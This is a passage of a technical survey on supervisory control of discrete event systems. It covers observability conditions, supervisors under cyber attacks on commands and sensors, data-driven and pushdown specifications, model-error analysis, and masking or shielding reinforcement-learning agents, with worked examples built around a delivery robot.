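Observability requires that if K allows an event after one string, it also allows the event after every other string in K that looks the same to the supervisor, wherever the plant can produce the event. *Deterministic and Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems under Cyber Attacks* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recalls the basic theorem that a supervisor can enforce exactly K if and only if K is controllable and observable.

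In the doorway example, K is not observable, because ε and h look alike and K contains c but not hc. Two smaller languages pass:

- {ε, c}: the supervisor blocks parking and allows the delivery.
- {ε, h}: the supervisor allows parking and blocks the delivery.

Both are also controllable, since there are no uncontrollable events. Their union is K, which no supervisor can enforce, so K has two maximal enforceable parts but no largest one.

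The union proof for controllable languages does not work for observable languages because observability compares two strings, which may come from different languages in the union. Here c comes from the first language and h from the second.

Hidden events can also be harmless. If the supervisor in the original robot example cannot observe the door closing, it can still enforce sup C(K) = {bc}, because it blocks the shortcut before any event occurs. If only safety matters, it can keep the stairs blocked whether or not the door is closed.

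When there is no largest answer, a designer can settle for a maximal one, meaning an enforceable part that isn't contained in any larger one. Cai and colleagues note that several procedures find such a part for prefix-closed specifications, but that for other specifications the resulting supervisor may be blocking. The theory also gives no reason to prefer one maximal answer to another, so in the doorway example the designer has to decide whether deliveries matter more than parking.

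### Stricter conditions that restore a largest answer

Another approach is to replace observability with a stricter condition that unions preserve. The older of the two main candidates is normality. A prefix-closed language K is normal if it contains every string of the plant that looks like one of its own strings:

K = P⁻¹(P(K)) ∩ L(G)

Here P⁻¹(P(K)) is the set of all strings that look like a string in K. A union of normal languages is normal because each string's look-alikes are all in the language that string came from. A largest controllable and normal part therefore always exists.

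The drawback of normality is that the supervisor can never block an event it cannot observe. If h is hidden, the supervisor cannot tell s from sh, so a normal language that contains s must also contain sh whenever the plant can produce it.

The delivery robot shows how requiring normality can rule out safe behaviour. Suppose only safety matters and the supervisor cannot see the robot take the stairs (d). It can still prevent every fall by blocking d, which leaves {ε, a, b, ac, au, bc}. But this language is not normal, because au looks the same as aud to the supervisor. Adding aud would make a fall possible, so a normal language has to leave out au. It must then also leave out a, because no supervisor can stop the door from closing (u). The largest controllable and normal part is {ε, b, bc}, so the robot can no longer deliver through the open door.

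Cai and colleagues proposed relative observability as a less restrictive alternative. They fix an ambient language C̄, which contains K̄ and lies inside L(G). The condition on σ stays the same, except that s′ may be any look-alike string in C̄, even one outside the language under test. A second condition requires that if s belongs to the language as a finished task, so does every look-alike string in C̄ that the plant marks.

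C̄ is the same for every candidate language, so each candidate must pass the test against the same look-alike strings. Any union of passing candidates therefore passes too, so a largest one exists. Relative observability is stricter than observability but less strict than normality, and it lets the supervisor block hidden events. Cai and colleagues suggest it could help where installing a sensor for every controllable event is too expensive, or where sensors may fail.

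A smaller ambient language makes the condition easier to meet. Cai and colleagues recommend using the language that the most permissive supervisor would allow if it could see every event, since control already rules out all other strings. For the robot with hidden stairs, this is {ε, a, b, ac, au, bc}. It does not contain aud, so the mismatch that ruled out au under normality disappears. The whole language meets the condition, and the robot can use the open door again.

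In the doorway example, the largest relatively observable part of K is only {ε, h}, under which the robot never delivers anything. A supervisor that could see everything would allow all of K, so K is the ambient language. (Every state counts as marked here.) Any candidate that contains c fails, because h is in K and hc is forbidden. Normality also gives {ε, h}.

If the designer instead forbids parking from the start, the specification and the ambient language both become {ε, c}. Relative observability then returns {ε, c}, but normality returns the empty language because under normality the supervisor cannot block h. With full observation, tightening a specification never adds a string to the result, but here it adds c. "Largest" therefore means largest relative to the chosen ambient language, and a designer who dislikes the result should try a different specification before giving up.

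Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2016), in *Characterizations and Effective Computation of Supremal Relatively Observable Sublanguages*, compute the result as a largest fixpoint, much as Wonham and Ramadge did for controllability. They rewrite the condition on σ as

D(K̄) ∩ L(G) ⊆ K̄

which has the same form as controllability, with D(K̄) in place of K̄Σu. D(K̄) contains every string tσ, with t in C̄, that looks like a string in K̄ ending in the same event σ. For regular languages, the repeated calculation stops after finitely many steps.

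However, this algorithm takes at least exponential time in the worst case. The supervisor can't tell exactly which state the plant is in, so it has to track the set of possible states, and a plant with m states has 2ᵐ such sets. Cai, Zhang and Wonham also found from experience that the calculation is easy to get wrong, so they recommend comparing its results with those of their earlier algorithm, which works directly on automata.

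### Attacks on the supervisor's commands

A supervisor often sends its commands over a network, where an attacker may change them. Zheng, Shu and Lin (2026), in *CA-Observability of Discrete Event Systems under Cyber Attacks*, assume that for some controllable events, which they call attackable, the attacker can enable what the supervisor has blocked and block what it has enabled. Write Σa for the set of these events. For safety, the designer has to assume that the attacker will enable them at the worst moment. A prefix-closed specification K must then satisfy

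K(Σu ∪ Σa) ∩ L(G) ⊆ K

This is ordinary controllability with the attackable events added to the uncontrollable ones. All the earlier results still apply, so a largest enforceable part exists and the same program can find it. Zheng and colleagues delete every state from which uncontrollable and attackable events alone can lead to a violation.

Suppose only safety matters for the delivery robot and an attacker can unblock the stairs (d). The program deletes X and state 3 as before. It now also deletes state 2, because the supervisor cannot rely on blocking d, and then state 1, because the door may close. States 0, 4 and 5 remain, so the supervisor blocks the shortcut. If the attacker can also unblock the shortcut, the program deletes state 0 too and finds no supervisor.

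This protects the robot from falling, but an attacker can still stop it from working. Suppose the attackable events are b and d. The supervisor blocks the shortcut and allows the long way, but the attacker can block the long way and keep the robot from ever leaving. Depending on the attack, the supervised system may produce anything from {ε} to {ε, b, bc}.

Safety depends on the larger of these languages. Wang, Shu and Lin (2025), in *Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems for Small Language Under Cyber Attacks*, study the smaller one, which contains the tasks that the system can perform under every attack. They point out that L(G), although always controllable, may fail the corresponding test for guaranteed tasks. In the example, L(G) contains b, but no supervisor can guarantee that b stays possible.

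A designer can also start from a set of required tasks and look for the smallest language that contains them and that a supervisor can guarantee. Intersections preserve the conditions that Wang and colleagues use, so if any such language exists, there is a smallest one. They show that such a language exists whenever the required tasks lie inside the largest part of L(G) that passes the test for guaranteed tasks.

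A designer usually wants one supervisor that is safe under every attack and can always perform the required tasks. Finding a supervisor for each guarantee is not enough, because the two supervisors may differ. Lin and colleagues therefore give conditions under which one supervisor makes the two languages equal, so that an attack cannot change what the system can do. If K is also Lm-closed, the supervised system can always finish, whatever the attacker does. When the conditions fail, Lin and colleagues suggest either learning more about the attacker, which may rule out some attacks, or restricting the system further.

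### Attacks on the sensors

The same three groups of researchers use a model in which an attacker can replace the reading of an event with any string from a given set. If the set contains ε, the attacker can erase the event. If it contains another event, the attacker can disguise the first as the second. If it contains longer strings, the attacker can insert events that never happened. When the engineer knows nothing about the attacker, the set contains every string of visible events.

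An attacker can make one sequence of events produce several observations. In an example by Wang and colleagues, the plant executes β, then a hidden event η, then α. The attacker can erase α, leave it unchanged or double it, so the supervisor may observe β, βα or βαα.

Zheng and colleagues adapt observability to this setting. They require that if K allows σ after s, then s can produce at least one reading after which σ is safe to allow, whichever string in K produced that reading. One reading is enough because the aim is to match the largest language the system could produce under some attack.

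A union of languages that pass the test can again fail it. For example, if the doorway has a sensor but an attacker can erase its reading, {ε, c} and {ε, h} each pass but their union does not. Zheng and colleagues prove that neither unions nor intersections preserve the new condition, whereas intersections do preserve ordinary observability. There may therefore be no smallest language containing K that satisfies the new condition, as well as no largest one inside K.

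They can still compute a safe answer in two steps. First, they delete every state from which uncontrollable or attackable events could lead to a forbidden state. Then, after each reading, the supervisor works out every state the plant might be in and blocks any event that would lead from one of them to a deleted or forbidden state. In the doorway example, this supervisor blocks the delivery because the second robot might already be there.

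The result may be stricter than necessary. The supervisor's list of possible states can include some that its own blocking has already made unreachable, and the supervisor may block further events to protect against them. Zheng and colleagues say that finding a maximal answer is still an open problem. Their bound on the running time is doubly exponential in the number of states, including those that describe the attacks. Their method covers only safety, and they leave nonblocking supervision for later work.

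### Working from data without a model

All these methods need a plant model. Liu and colleagues ask what an engineer can enforce with only a list of events and three finite sets of strings:

- D contains strings that the engineer has seen the plant produce.
- Dm contains the observed strings that finished a task.
- D⁻ contains strings that the engineer knows to be impossible. For example, a machine cannot produce anything before somebody turns it on.

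Infinitely many automata usually fit such data. The real plant is one of them, so a supervisor that works for all of them also works for the real plant.

Let E be the set of acceptable strings. The engineer can only aim for tasks that are both acceptable and observed, so the specification is K = Dm ∩ E. Liu and colleagues prove that a supervisor can enforce a nonempty K on every plant that fits the data if and only if, for every s in K̄ and every uncontrollable event σ,

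sσ ∈ K̄ ∪ D⁻

L(G) no longer appears because it is unknown. The ordinary test ignores an uncontrollable event if the plant model lacks it, but without L(G) the engineer has to assume that every uncontrollable event can happen at every point unless D⁻ rules it out.

For the delivery robot, one observed trip by the long way gives D = Dm = {bc}. To enforce K = {bc}, the engineer must also know that neither u nor v can occur at the start, after b or after bc. D⁻ must therefore contain u, v, bu, bv, bcu and bcv, and the guarantee fails if any of these strings is possible.

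Liu and colleagues apply the test to their navigating robot, whose only uncontrollable event is the disturbance d. The acceptable strings are E = {ae, acb, adf, bcf}.

| | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| Observed (D) | ae, adf, bcf | acb, acd, bcf |
| Observed to reach the goal (Dm) | adf, bcf | acb, bcf |
| Known to be impossible (D⁻) | d, bd, aed, add, bcd, adfd, bcfd | d, bd, bcd, acbd, bcfd |
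| Specification (K) | adf, bcf | acb, bcf |
| Can a supervisor enforce all of K? | yes | no |

With the first data set, adding d to the prefixes of K gives seven strings. One of them, ad, is a prefix of K, and D⁻ contains the other six.

The second data set fails for two reasons. The engineer has seen acd, in which the disturbance pushes the robot into danger, so no further data could make acb safe. The data also do not show whether ad is possible. If it is impossible, adding it to D⁻ would remove only this second problem.

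When the test fails, a largest enforceable part still exists, because unions preserve the new condition. To find it, Liu and colleagues arrange the strings in a tree and mark as forbidden every point where the data do not account for some uncontrollable event. They then run the standard algorithm with the observed behaviour as the plant. For the second data set, the result is {bcf}, which is the largest part that the data can justify, though a full model might justify more.

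A supervisor that passes the test may still be of little use. With the first data set, the supervisor blocks every move after a, including c and e, which the real robot could make there. The robot can then reach the goal only if the disturbance pushes it onto the other route, so it may wait forever even though the supervised system is nonblocking. The smaller result from the second data set avoids this problem because it sends the robot along the route that starts with b.

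More observations do not always help either. Each new string in K adds prefixes that the engineer has to check against every uncontrollable event, so D⁻ may have to grow too. The data are finite, so the language that the supervisor enforces is also finite. A robot that repeats its rounds indefinitely would eventually produce a string longer than any in that language.

### Errors in the model

An engineer who does have a model may want to know how wrong it can be before the supervisor fails. Shih and colleagues represent errors as extra transitions in the plant. They keep the supervisor fixed and look for the largest sets of extra transitions under which the system still satisfies its safety rule. Any subset of such a set is also safe, because removing transitions cannot create new behaviour.

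Shih and colleagues' example of a machine and a one-part buffer has only seven transitions, but 101 others are conceivable, which gives 2¹⁰¹ possible sets of them. Most make no physical sense, such as those in which the machine outputs parts it never received. The researchers therefore use a large language model to list the plausible faults, and a conventional program then tests every combination of those faults.

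With GPT-5.2, they obtained these results:

| System | Conceivable transitions | Faults listed | Judged feasible by the researchers | Largest safe sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine and buffer | 108 | 18 | 16 | 1 |
| Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine | 64 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Alternating bit protocol, for unreliable channels | 2,048 | 16 | 10 | 2 |

The first column of numbers includes transitions already in the model. The buffer's supervisor tolerates 15 of the 18 listed faults together. Therac-25 tolerates an operator who presses "enter" repeatedly, but not one who selects electron therapy by mistake and then changes the mode. Shih and colleagues identify this as the flaw that caused the machine's real accidents, in which patients received radiation overdoses. The protocol again has no single largest set of tolerated faults, because the system tolerates either of two sets but not both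 together.

The remaining safety guarantee covers only the faults on the list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the other model in the study, listed 60 feasible faults for the protocol, and only five of them were also on GPT-5.2's list. A guarantee based on GPT-5.2's list therefore leaves out at least 55. However, the testing program had not finished running on Claude's longer list after 24 hours.

A more permissive supervisor may also depend on more of the model. Suppose the delivery robot can fall inside the shortcut, but the model omits this. The supervisor that blocks the shortcut would prevent the fall, even though its designer never considered that risk, while the supervisor that blocks only the stairs would allow it.

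*On Robust Supervisory Control of Metric Discrete Event Systems for scLTL Specifications* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no guarantee with a distance. The designer assigns a distance to each pair of states and a limit on the disturbance at each state. The method treats the disturbance as an opponent in a game and finds a supervisor that minimizes how far from its goal the system can end up. This suits tasks where getting close to the goal has some value. It is less suitable for a rule such as "never fall", unless the distances reflect danger, because the state nearest the goal may be one from which the system could fall, such as the top of a staircase.

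### Specifications that need unlimited memory

No finite automaton can represent some rules. Suppose a warehouse robot may never unload more parcels than it has loaded. A finite automaton can count only up to a fixed number, so it cannot represent this rule if the number of parcels is unlimited. A pushdown automaton can, because it stores one symbol for each parcel on board in a stack, a memory of unlimited size in which it can read and change only the top symbol.

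The largest enforceable part still exists, since the union proof does not depend on the languages being regular, but computing it is difficult. In *A Note on the Properties of the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage* (2008), Griffin presented an algorithm for prefix-closed languages, with a finite automaton for the plant and a deterministic pushdown automaton for the specification, and stated that a deterministic pushdown automaton can represent the result.

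Schmuck, Schneider and colleagues, in *Extending Supervisory Controller Synthesis to Deterministic Pushdown Automata*, later found a counterexample to the algorithm. The plant executes *a* any number of times, then may execute *b* once, and then *u* once. Only *u* is uncontrollable. The specification allows *b* after one or more *a*'s, but allows *u* only if there were at least two. Only the string *ab* violates controllability, because the plant can follow it with *u*, which the specification forbids. The correct result is therefore the specification without *ab*.

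Griffin's algorithm removes b and leaves only strings of a's. In the pushdown automaton for this specification, each a adds a symbol to the stack and b removes one. Whether u may follow depends on the symbol underneath, which the automaton cannot read when it executes b. The automaton therefore uses the same transition for ab, aab and every longer string, so deleting it to prevent ab also removes the others. The supervisor is still safe, so a safety test would not reveal the mistake.

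The corrected method first splits each state into copies, one for each symbol that can be on top of the stack. It can then delete only the copy that causes the problem. Deleting copies may leave the system blocking, so the full calculation alternates this step with one that removes blocking, as the algorithm for finite automata does. Schmuck and colleagues implemented their step as an extension to libFAUDES and cite a companion paper showing that a deterministic pushdown automaton can represent the final supervisor.

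The method still needs a finite automaton for the plant. Schmuck and colleagues report that earlier work has shown that no algorithm can carry out the step that removes controllability problems if both the plant and the specification require a pushdown automaton.

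## Training a reinforcement-learning agent under the supervisor

A reinforcement-learning agent can learn from rewards which of the permitted events to choose, while the supervisor keeps it within the specification both during training and afterwards. The procedure is:

1. Before training, compute the supervisor's table, which gives the set V(z) of events to block in each remaining product state z.
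2. Start each run in the pair (s, z), where s is the starting state of the agent's MDP and z is the supervisor's starting state.
3. Remove the events in V(z) from the actions available in s. This step is called masking.
4. Let the agent choose one of the remaining actions.
5. Observe the reward, the next MDP state s′ and every event that occurred, including uncontrollable ones. Follow those events in the supervisor's automaton from z to its next state z′.
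6. Update the agent's estimates for the pair (s, z), and continue from (s′, z′).

The MDP can be much more detailed than the model used to compute the supervisor. To earn a high return, a real delivery robot might need to know its battery level and the traffic on the long way, but neither affects whether it may take the stairs. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review in *Communications of the ACM*, notes that a drone's safety model can likewise omit the temperature and the destination.

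Masking may leave the agent with no action to choose. A nonblocking supervisor ensures that some event remains possible until the task is finished, but that event may be uncontrollable. The agent then needs a "wait" action, which *Planning, Learning and Control Under Uncertainty Based on Discrete Event Systems* (Neto, 2010) includes for this reason.

An agent that is allowed to wait may wait forever. The supervisor only keeps a delivery possible, so the rewards have to favor delivering over waiting. Random exploration helps during training, because an agent that keeps trying every permitted action will eventually try the right one, but this help ends when the engineer turns exploration off.

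### Why the agent needs the supervisor's state

*Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) gives the example of an agent on a 4 × 4 grid that must not move right twice in a row. The agent may move right from a cell it entered by moving up, but not from the same cell if it entered by moving right. The cell alone doesn't determine which actions to mask, so the supervisor has to track the last move.

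The agent needs this information too. Suppose it is trying to reach the goal in as few moves as possible, and the goal is the cell to its right. If the agent has just moved up, it can reach the goal in one move. If it has just moved right, it needs three: up, right and down. An agent that keeps one estimate per cell records that the goal is one move away, and it uses that figure even when it is about to enter the cell by moving right, so it underestimates the length of that route by two moves. With the pairs, the two situations have separate estimates, and both can be correct.

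An MDP requires that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018) points out that a rule about history breaks this requirement, and restores it by pairing the agent's states with those of an automaton that tracks the rule. In *Pure-Past Action Masking*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) prove that the best policy on these pairs earns as much reward as the best rule-abiding policy that could consult the entire history. Their proof assumes that the mask always leaves at least one action available.

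Tracking the supervisor's state along with the MDP's makes the learning problem larger. If the MDP has a thousand states and the supervisor has ten, there may be 10,000 pairs, and an agent that stores its estimates in a table has to visit each relevant pair many times.

Chen deliberately keeps one estimate per cell, because the aim is to obey the rule during training while learning the best policy for the problem *without* the rule. This can work if every action remains available in every cell by some route. But the resulting policy may break the rule without the supervisor and may be a poor choice with one. An agent that has to obey the rule permanently should learn on the pairs.

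### Why uncontrollable events need their own names

The supervisor must receive uncontrollable events as named events, even though an MDP can leave them implicit in its transition probabilities. For example, when the robot tries to deliver by the shortcut, the MDP might assign a probability of 0.9 to success and 0.1 to ending up in front of a closed door.

If only safety matters, the supervisor allows the shortcut and blocks the stairs. But if the supervisor is told only that the agent chose c, it moves to state 5, "delivered", regardless of the outcome. In one case out of ten, the robot is actually in state 2, in front of the stairs, and the supervisor no longer blocks them. To prevent this, the environment has to report u when the door closes. The probabilities can stay in the MDP, as long as each outcome is labeled with the event that caused it.

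Event names also matter before training. The controllability test and the deletion algorithm check for events in Σu, so they cannot guard against a door closing if the model represents it only as a transition probability.

But the learning program must not treat these events as the agent's own choices. If u were on the list of actions, the agent would learn to avoid closing the door, which it doesn't control. In Zielinski's (2021) master's thesis on learning in factories, *Controle Flexível de Sistemas a Eventos Discretos Utilizando Simulação de Ambiente*, the program picks one controllable event for the agent at each training step and draws an uncontrollable one according to the given probabilities. It then selects at random which of the candidates occurs. After training, the agent chooses only among controllable events.

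### Q-learning with a mask

Q-learning is one of the simplest reinforcement-learning methods. For each state s and action a, the agent stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it will collect if it takes a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step it compares the old estimate with a new target, which is the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

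Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the target. To keep exploring, the agent usually follows an ε-greedy rule, picking a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest estimate otherwise.

Raman and colleagues add a supervisor to this method. The listing below follows their algorithm but gives two details of the updates more fully. In the listing, z is the combined state of everything that tracks history.

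```
Input: automaton of safe sequences, automaton of unsafe sequences,
       reward machine

 1  complete both automata, so that each can follow every event
 2  create a table of Q-values for every z
 3  for each episode
 4      put the MDP, the automata and the reward machine in their starting states
 5      until the episode ends
 6          a := ε-greedy choice among actions that violate neither automaton
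 7          carry out a and observe s′
 8          move the reward machine according to s′ and read off the reward r
 9          move both automata according to a, which gives the new z′
10          if s′ is final, target := r
11          otherwise, target := r + γ · (highest Q-value at (s′, z′)

among actions the mask allows there)
12          Q(s, z, a) := Q(s, z, a) + α · (target − Q(s, z, a))
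13          s := s′, z := z′
```

**Line 1** lets the engineer describe the rules as safe sequences, unsafe sequences or both. In the automaton for safe sequences, every missing event leads to an error state. In the automaton for unsafe sequences, every missing event leads back to the start, which can cause it to miss violations. Suppose the unsafe sequences are two left turns in a row (ll) and two right turns in a row (rr), and the engineer draws only those two paths. After l, the event r is missing, so the automaton returns to its start without recording the right turn and does not detect the violation in lrr. Raman and colleagues list lrr among the strings their automaton detects, but an engineer applying the construction to another rule would need to test such overlaps.

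Lines 2 to 4 set up the pairing. The number of tables is the product of the state counts of the two automata and the reward machine, which is an automaton that sets the reward according to what the agent has achieved so far. The reward machine can penalize a bad sequence, but only the mask in line 6 can prevent one.

Lines 6 to 9 carry out one step of the supervised system. The mask comes before the ε-greedy choice, so even a random exploratory action obeys the rules. The algorithm has no separate line for uncontrollable events, and Raman and colleagues do not explain how their program triggers them. A working program has to let the environment produce these events and update the automata when they occur.

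Line 11 applies the mask a second time, which a programmer can easily miss. The original algorithm shows an ordinary maximum, and the requirement that a′ also respect the automata appears only in the sentence after it. Without this restriction, the target may depend on an action that the agent can never take. Suppose all estimates start at 0, the reward is −10 and γ is 0.9. In the next state, the best permitted action is worth −50, and a blocked action still has its initial estimate of 0 because the agent can never try it. The correct target is −10 + 0.9 × (−50) = −55. The unrestricted maximum gives −10, so the agent learns to seek out states where blocked actions have high estimates. If all returns were positive, the zeros would rarely be the maximum and the mistake could go unnoticed.

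*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) gives the same restricted maximum for deep Q-networks, which replace the table with a neural network. Unlike the table, a network does not leave the values of untried actions at 0, but its estimates for them are no more reliable.

**Lines 10 and 12** differ from the original, whose printed update at the end of an episode adds αr without subtracting the old estimate. This is probably a misprint. With α = 0.1 and a final reward of −1, the printed update would take the estimate from 0 to −10 after a hundred visits, when it should settle at −1.

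### The pick-up experiment

Raman and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated agent that collects three items from a grid and returns to its starting point. The agent has to unload the items in the order 3, 2, 1. Since the last item it picks up is the first it unloads, it has to pick them up in the order 1, 2, 3. It can turn left or right, go forwards or backwards, and pick up or drop each item. The only uncontrollable event is that the agent may accidentally drop item 1 while carrying all three.

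The supervisor enforces two rules:

- The agent must not make a U-turn, meaning two left turns or two right turns in a row.
- After an accidental drop, it must immediately drop items 2 and 3 and then pick up all three again in order.

The second rule works only if the accident has its own event name. If the model treated the accident as one possible outcome of moving forwards, the automaton would register only a forward move and the recovery would never begin. During the recovery, the mask leaves a single action at each step. The supervisor still only blocks events, but the agent must act at every step, so it is in effect forced to take that action.

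The reward machine encourages the original pick-up order by penalizing each step. The penalty is 10 until the agent has item 1, 8 until it also has item 2, 6 until it has all three, and 1 after that. The agent can still pick up the items in the wrong order, but the penalty is then 20 for each later step.

Training ran for 500,000 episodes of at most 60 steps, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The exploration rate ε began at 0.25 and fell by 5% every 10,000 episodes, ending at about 0.019. At that point the agent completed the task in about 95% of episodes. With exploration off, it completed the task optimally every time, so the failures came from random exploratory actions.

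The experiment shows that Q-learning can find a good policy under history-dependent rules. Raman and colleagues do not compare the agent with an unsupervised one, so the experiment does not show how much the rules slowed the agent down or reduced its performance. They also assume throughout that the specification is controllable, so the learning algorithm never computes sup C(K).

### Why the mask needs the largest enforceable part

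The assumption matters because line 6 checks only one step ahead. It removes an action that itself violates the specification, which is not enough if an uncontrollable event can violate the specification later.

Suppose the delivery robot learns under its original specification, K = {ac, audc, bc}. None of the robot's own actions violates K, so the mask removes nothing and the robot can still fall. If the door closes on one trip in ten and the robot falls on one climb in ten, a robot that always tries the shortcut and takes the stairs when the door closes will fall about 100 times in 10,000 training runs. It could learn from a penalty for falling, but it would have to fall to receive the penalty.

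A mask that looked two steps ahead would block the stairs and leave the robot stuck behind the door. It would have to look further ahead to keep the robot out of the shortcut, and no fixed number of steps works for every system. In the review's example of a drone in the wind, some cells three moves away from a building are dangerous because the wind can force the drone into the building whatever the drone does. A program finds these cells by working backwards from the collisions, as the deletion algorithm does.

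An engineer can sometimes do this reasoning by hand. Varricchione and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank whose valve, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. Water flows in at up to 2 litres a second. Their mask therefore allows the agent to open the valve only when the tank holds at most 93 litres, because the level may reach 99 before the valve can close. If the mask only forbade opening the valve when the tank was full, the tank could overflow.

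For a finite automaton, it is safer to compute sup C(K) first and use it to mask the agent's actions. One step of look-ahead is then enough, because only the agent's own actions can lead out of the remaining states. For the delivery robot, the mask removes action a at the start, and the agent learns to take the long way.

The mask still relies on a correct model. If the real system reaches a state missing from the supervisor's table, the mask has no entry for it. The review recommends a fallback for these cases, such as braking or landing.

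### Masking actions or replacing them

A mask restricts the agent's actions before it chooses. A shield can also let the agent choose freely and then replace any unsafe action with a safe one. The review calls these two methods pre-shielding and post-shielding. A supervisor does only pre-shielding, since it never chooses an event.

Replacement is easier to add to existing software because it does not change the learning algorithm. Masking requires an algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, such as the maskable versions of deep Q-learning and of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that improves a policy in small steps.

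Neither approach prevents the agent from converging. As the review explains, a fixed shield and the original MDP together form another MDP, so any algorithm that converges on MDPs also converges on this one. It converges to the best policy that the shield allows, which may yield less reward than the best policy overall. The argument no longer applies if the shield changes during training.

Shields often make learning faster, because the agent spends no time on actions that end in failure. The review demonstrates this with a simulated drone delivering a package while a second drone may try to collide with it. Over five runs, the agent with a mask learned on average in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed, and it never had a collision. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward. But the task suits a shield unusually well, because the hard part was avoiding the other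 drone, and the shield did that for the agent.

A strict shield can also slow learning, because it keeps the agent from reaching unsafe states where it may learn something about its task. If the shield always substitutes the same safe action, the agent tries that action far too often and others too rarely. The review suggests substituting an action close to the agent's choice or, if the agent ranks its actions, the next one on its list.

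The designer must also decide which action should get the credit. Suppose the delivery robot selects the shortcut, but the shield sends it the long way instead, and the trip takes two steps with a penalty of 1 each.

| What the agent updates | Estimate for the shortcut | Estimate for the long way |
|---|---|---|
| the action it asked for | −2 | unchanged |
| the action the shield carried out | unchanged | −2 |
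| the action it asked for, with a penalty of 1 | −3 | unchanged |

The table shows the values that the estimates approach after many trips. Updating the requested action is consistent as long as the shield stays in place, because requesting the shortcut does lead to a two-step trip. But the estimate does not measure the value of the real shortcut, so it becomes misleading if someone removes the shield. Updating the executed action gives a correct value for the long way. But if the estimate for the shortcut started at 0, the agent will keep requesting it and the shield will keep intervening.

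The review recommends crediting the executed action, but Krasowski and colleagues found that the effect of doing so depends on the learning algorithm. They trained a simulated drone to hold its position, using five algorithms with ten runs each. When the shield replaced actions, crediting the executed one lowered performance, and adding a penalty to the requested one gave the best results. The drop was clearest with PPO, which assumes that its training data come from its own current policy, so actions picked by the shield violate that assumption. The review's advice is better suited to algorithms like Q-learning that can learn from actions chosen in any way. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty where possible and crediting the executed action only with such algorithms.

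A mask over a finite set of actions avoids the problem, because the agent's choice is always the action executed. Replacement did better than masking on average in the drone experiment, but this is weak evidence for systems with discrete events. Most of the algorithms there chose from a continuous range of actions, for which the researchers had to devise a new and rather restrictive mask. They report that masking is easy to implement and performs well when the actions are discrete. Masking is therefore the natural first choice for an agent under a supervisor whenever the learning software supports it.

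### Earlier work on learning under supervision

Neto's doctoral thesis connected supervisory control with reinforcement learning twelve years before the paper by Raman and colleagues, who believed theirs was the first to do so. In the thesis, a supervisor specifies what a robot may do, and a form of Q-learning finds the best policy within those limits. One supervisor keeps the simulated robot from heading into walls, and another regulates how it deals with a person it meets. Time is continuous in Neto's model, so the discount on a future reward depends on how long each event takes to occur rather than on the number of steps. The thesis also covers robots that cannot observe every event.

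Neto traces the general idea further back, to work from the late 1990s in which a programmer wrote part of an agent's policy and left some choices for the agent to learn. That method also finds the best policy within the programmer's limits, which is generally not the best policy overall.

Research on shields developed largely separately from supervisory control theory. The review dates the first papers on shielded reinforcement learning to 2018 and notes that supervisory control theory offers a general framework for this work. Other researchers have used learning to find the supervisor itself, as in *Bounded Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning of Supervisors for Stochastic Discrete Event Systems* (2021).

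Zielinski's thesis comes closest to the full procedure because it computes the supremal controllable sublanguage before learning begins. It appeared a year before the paper by Raman and colleagues. Its example is a car factory in which buffers must never overflow and each machine must handle the right type of car. Combining the plant with these rules gives 18,630 states, and the resulting supervisor has 1,309. Zielinski then converts the supervisor into an MDP by adding rewards and probabilities.

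The agent decides only whether to fit a car with optional equipment and whether to rework or discard a car that fails inspection. Zielinski deliberately left these decisions out of the specification. A fixed limit on rework would have required many more states to count the attempts, and the best limit depends on costs that change. Zielinski reports that the trained agent performed nine times better than decisions made without learning. This comparison measures the benefit of learning, but not how much more the agent could have earned without the supervisor.

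## Measuring what the agent gives up

A comparison of a supervised agent with an unsupervised one gives a single number, but several causes can contribute to it. The most rewarding behaviour may break the rule, the supervisor may be stricter than the rule requires, or training may stop short of the best policy. Four returns help to separate these causes:

- The unrestricted return is the highest expected return of any policy when there is no rule.
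- The safe return is the highest expected return of any policy that is certain never to break the rule.
- The supervised return is the highest expected return of any policy under the supervisor.
- The learned return is the expected return of the policy that training actually produces under the supervisor.

If the supervisor prevents every violation, no return in this list can be higher than the one before it. The rule itself causes the drop from the unrestricted to the safe return, so no supervisor can avoid that drop. A drop from the safe to the supervised return means the supervisor blocks more than the rule requires. Any remaining drop comes from a shortfall in training.

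Comparing an agent trained with a supervisor to one trained without may not measure any of these drops, because the unsupervised agent can also fall short of its best possible return. The supervised agent may even get a higher return if the supervisor makes the task easier to learn.

### The delivery robot's returns

Suppose the reward for a delivery is 10 through the open shortcut, 8 by the stairs and 6 by the long way. The reward for falling or getting stuck behind the door is 0, and there is no discounting. In state 1, there is a 0.1 probability that the door closes before the robot can deliver. In state 3, the robot falls with probability 0.05.

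Taking the stairs is then worth 0.95 × 8 = 7.6. A robot that enters the shortcut and takes the stairs if the door closes gets an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 7.6 = 9.76.

| Policy | Expected return | Chance of a fall | Chance of getting stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, then the stairs if the door closes | 9.76 | 0.5% | 0 |
| Shortcut, then wait if the door closes | 9 | 0 | 10% |
| Long way | 6 | 0 | 0 |

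If the rule is "never fall", the unrestricted return is 9.76 and the safe return is 9. A supervisor that enforces only safety blocks the stairs, and the supervised return is also 9. The nonblocking supervisor also blocks the shortcut, which reduces the supervised return to 6.

Under the nonblocking supervisor, the robot therefore gives up 3.76 in total, 0.76 to ensure that it never falls and 3 to ensure that it can always finish. A designer who regards being able to finish as part of the rule would attribute the whole 3.76 to the rule.

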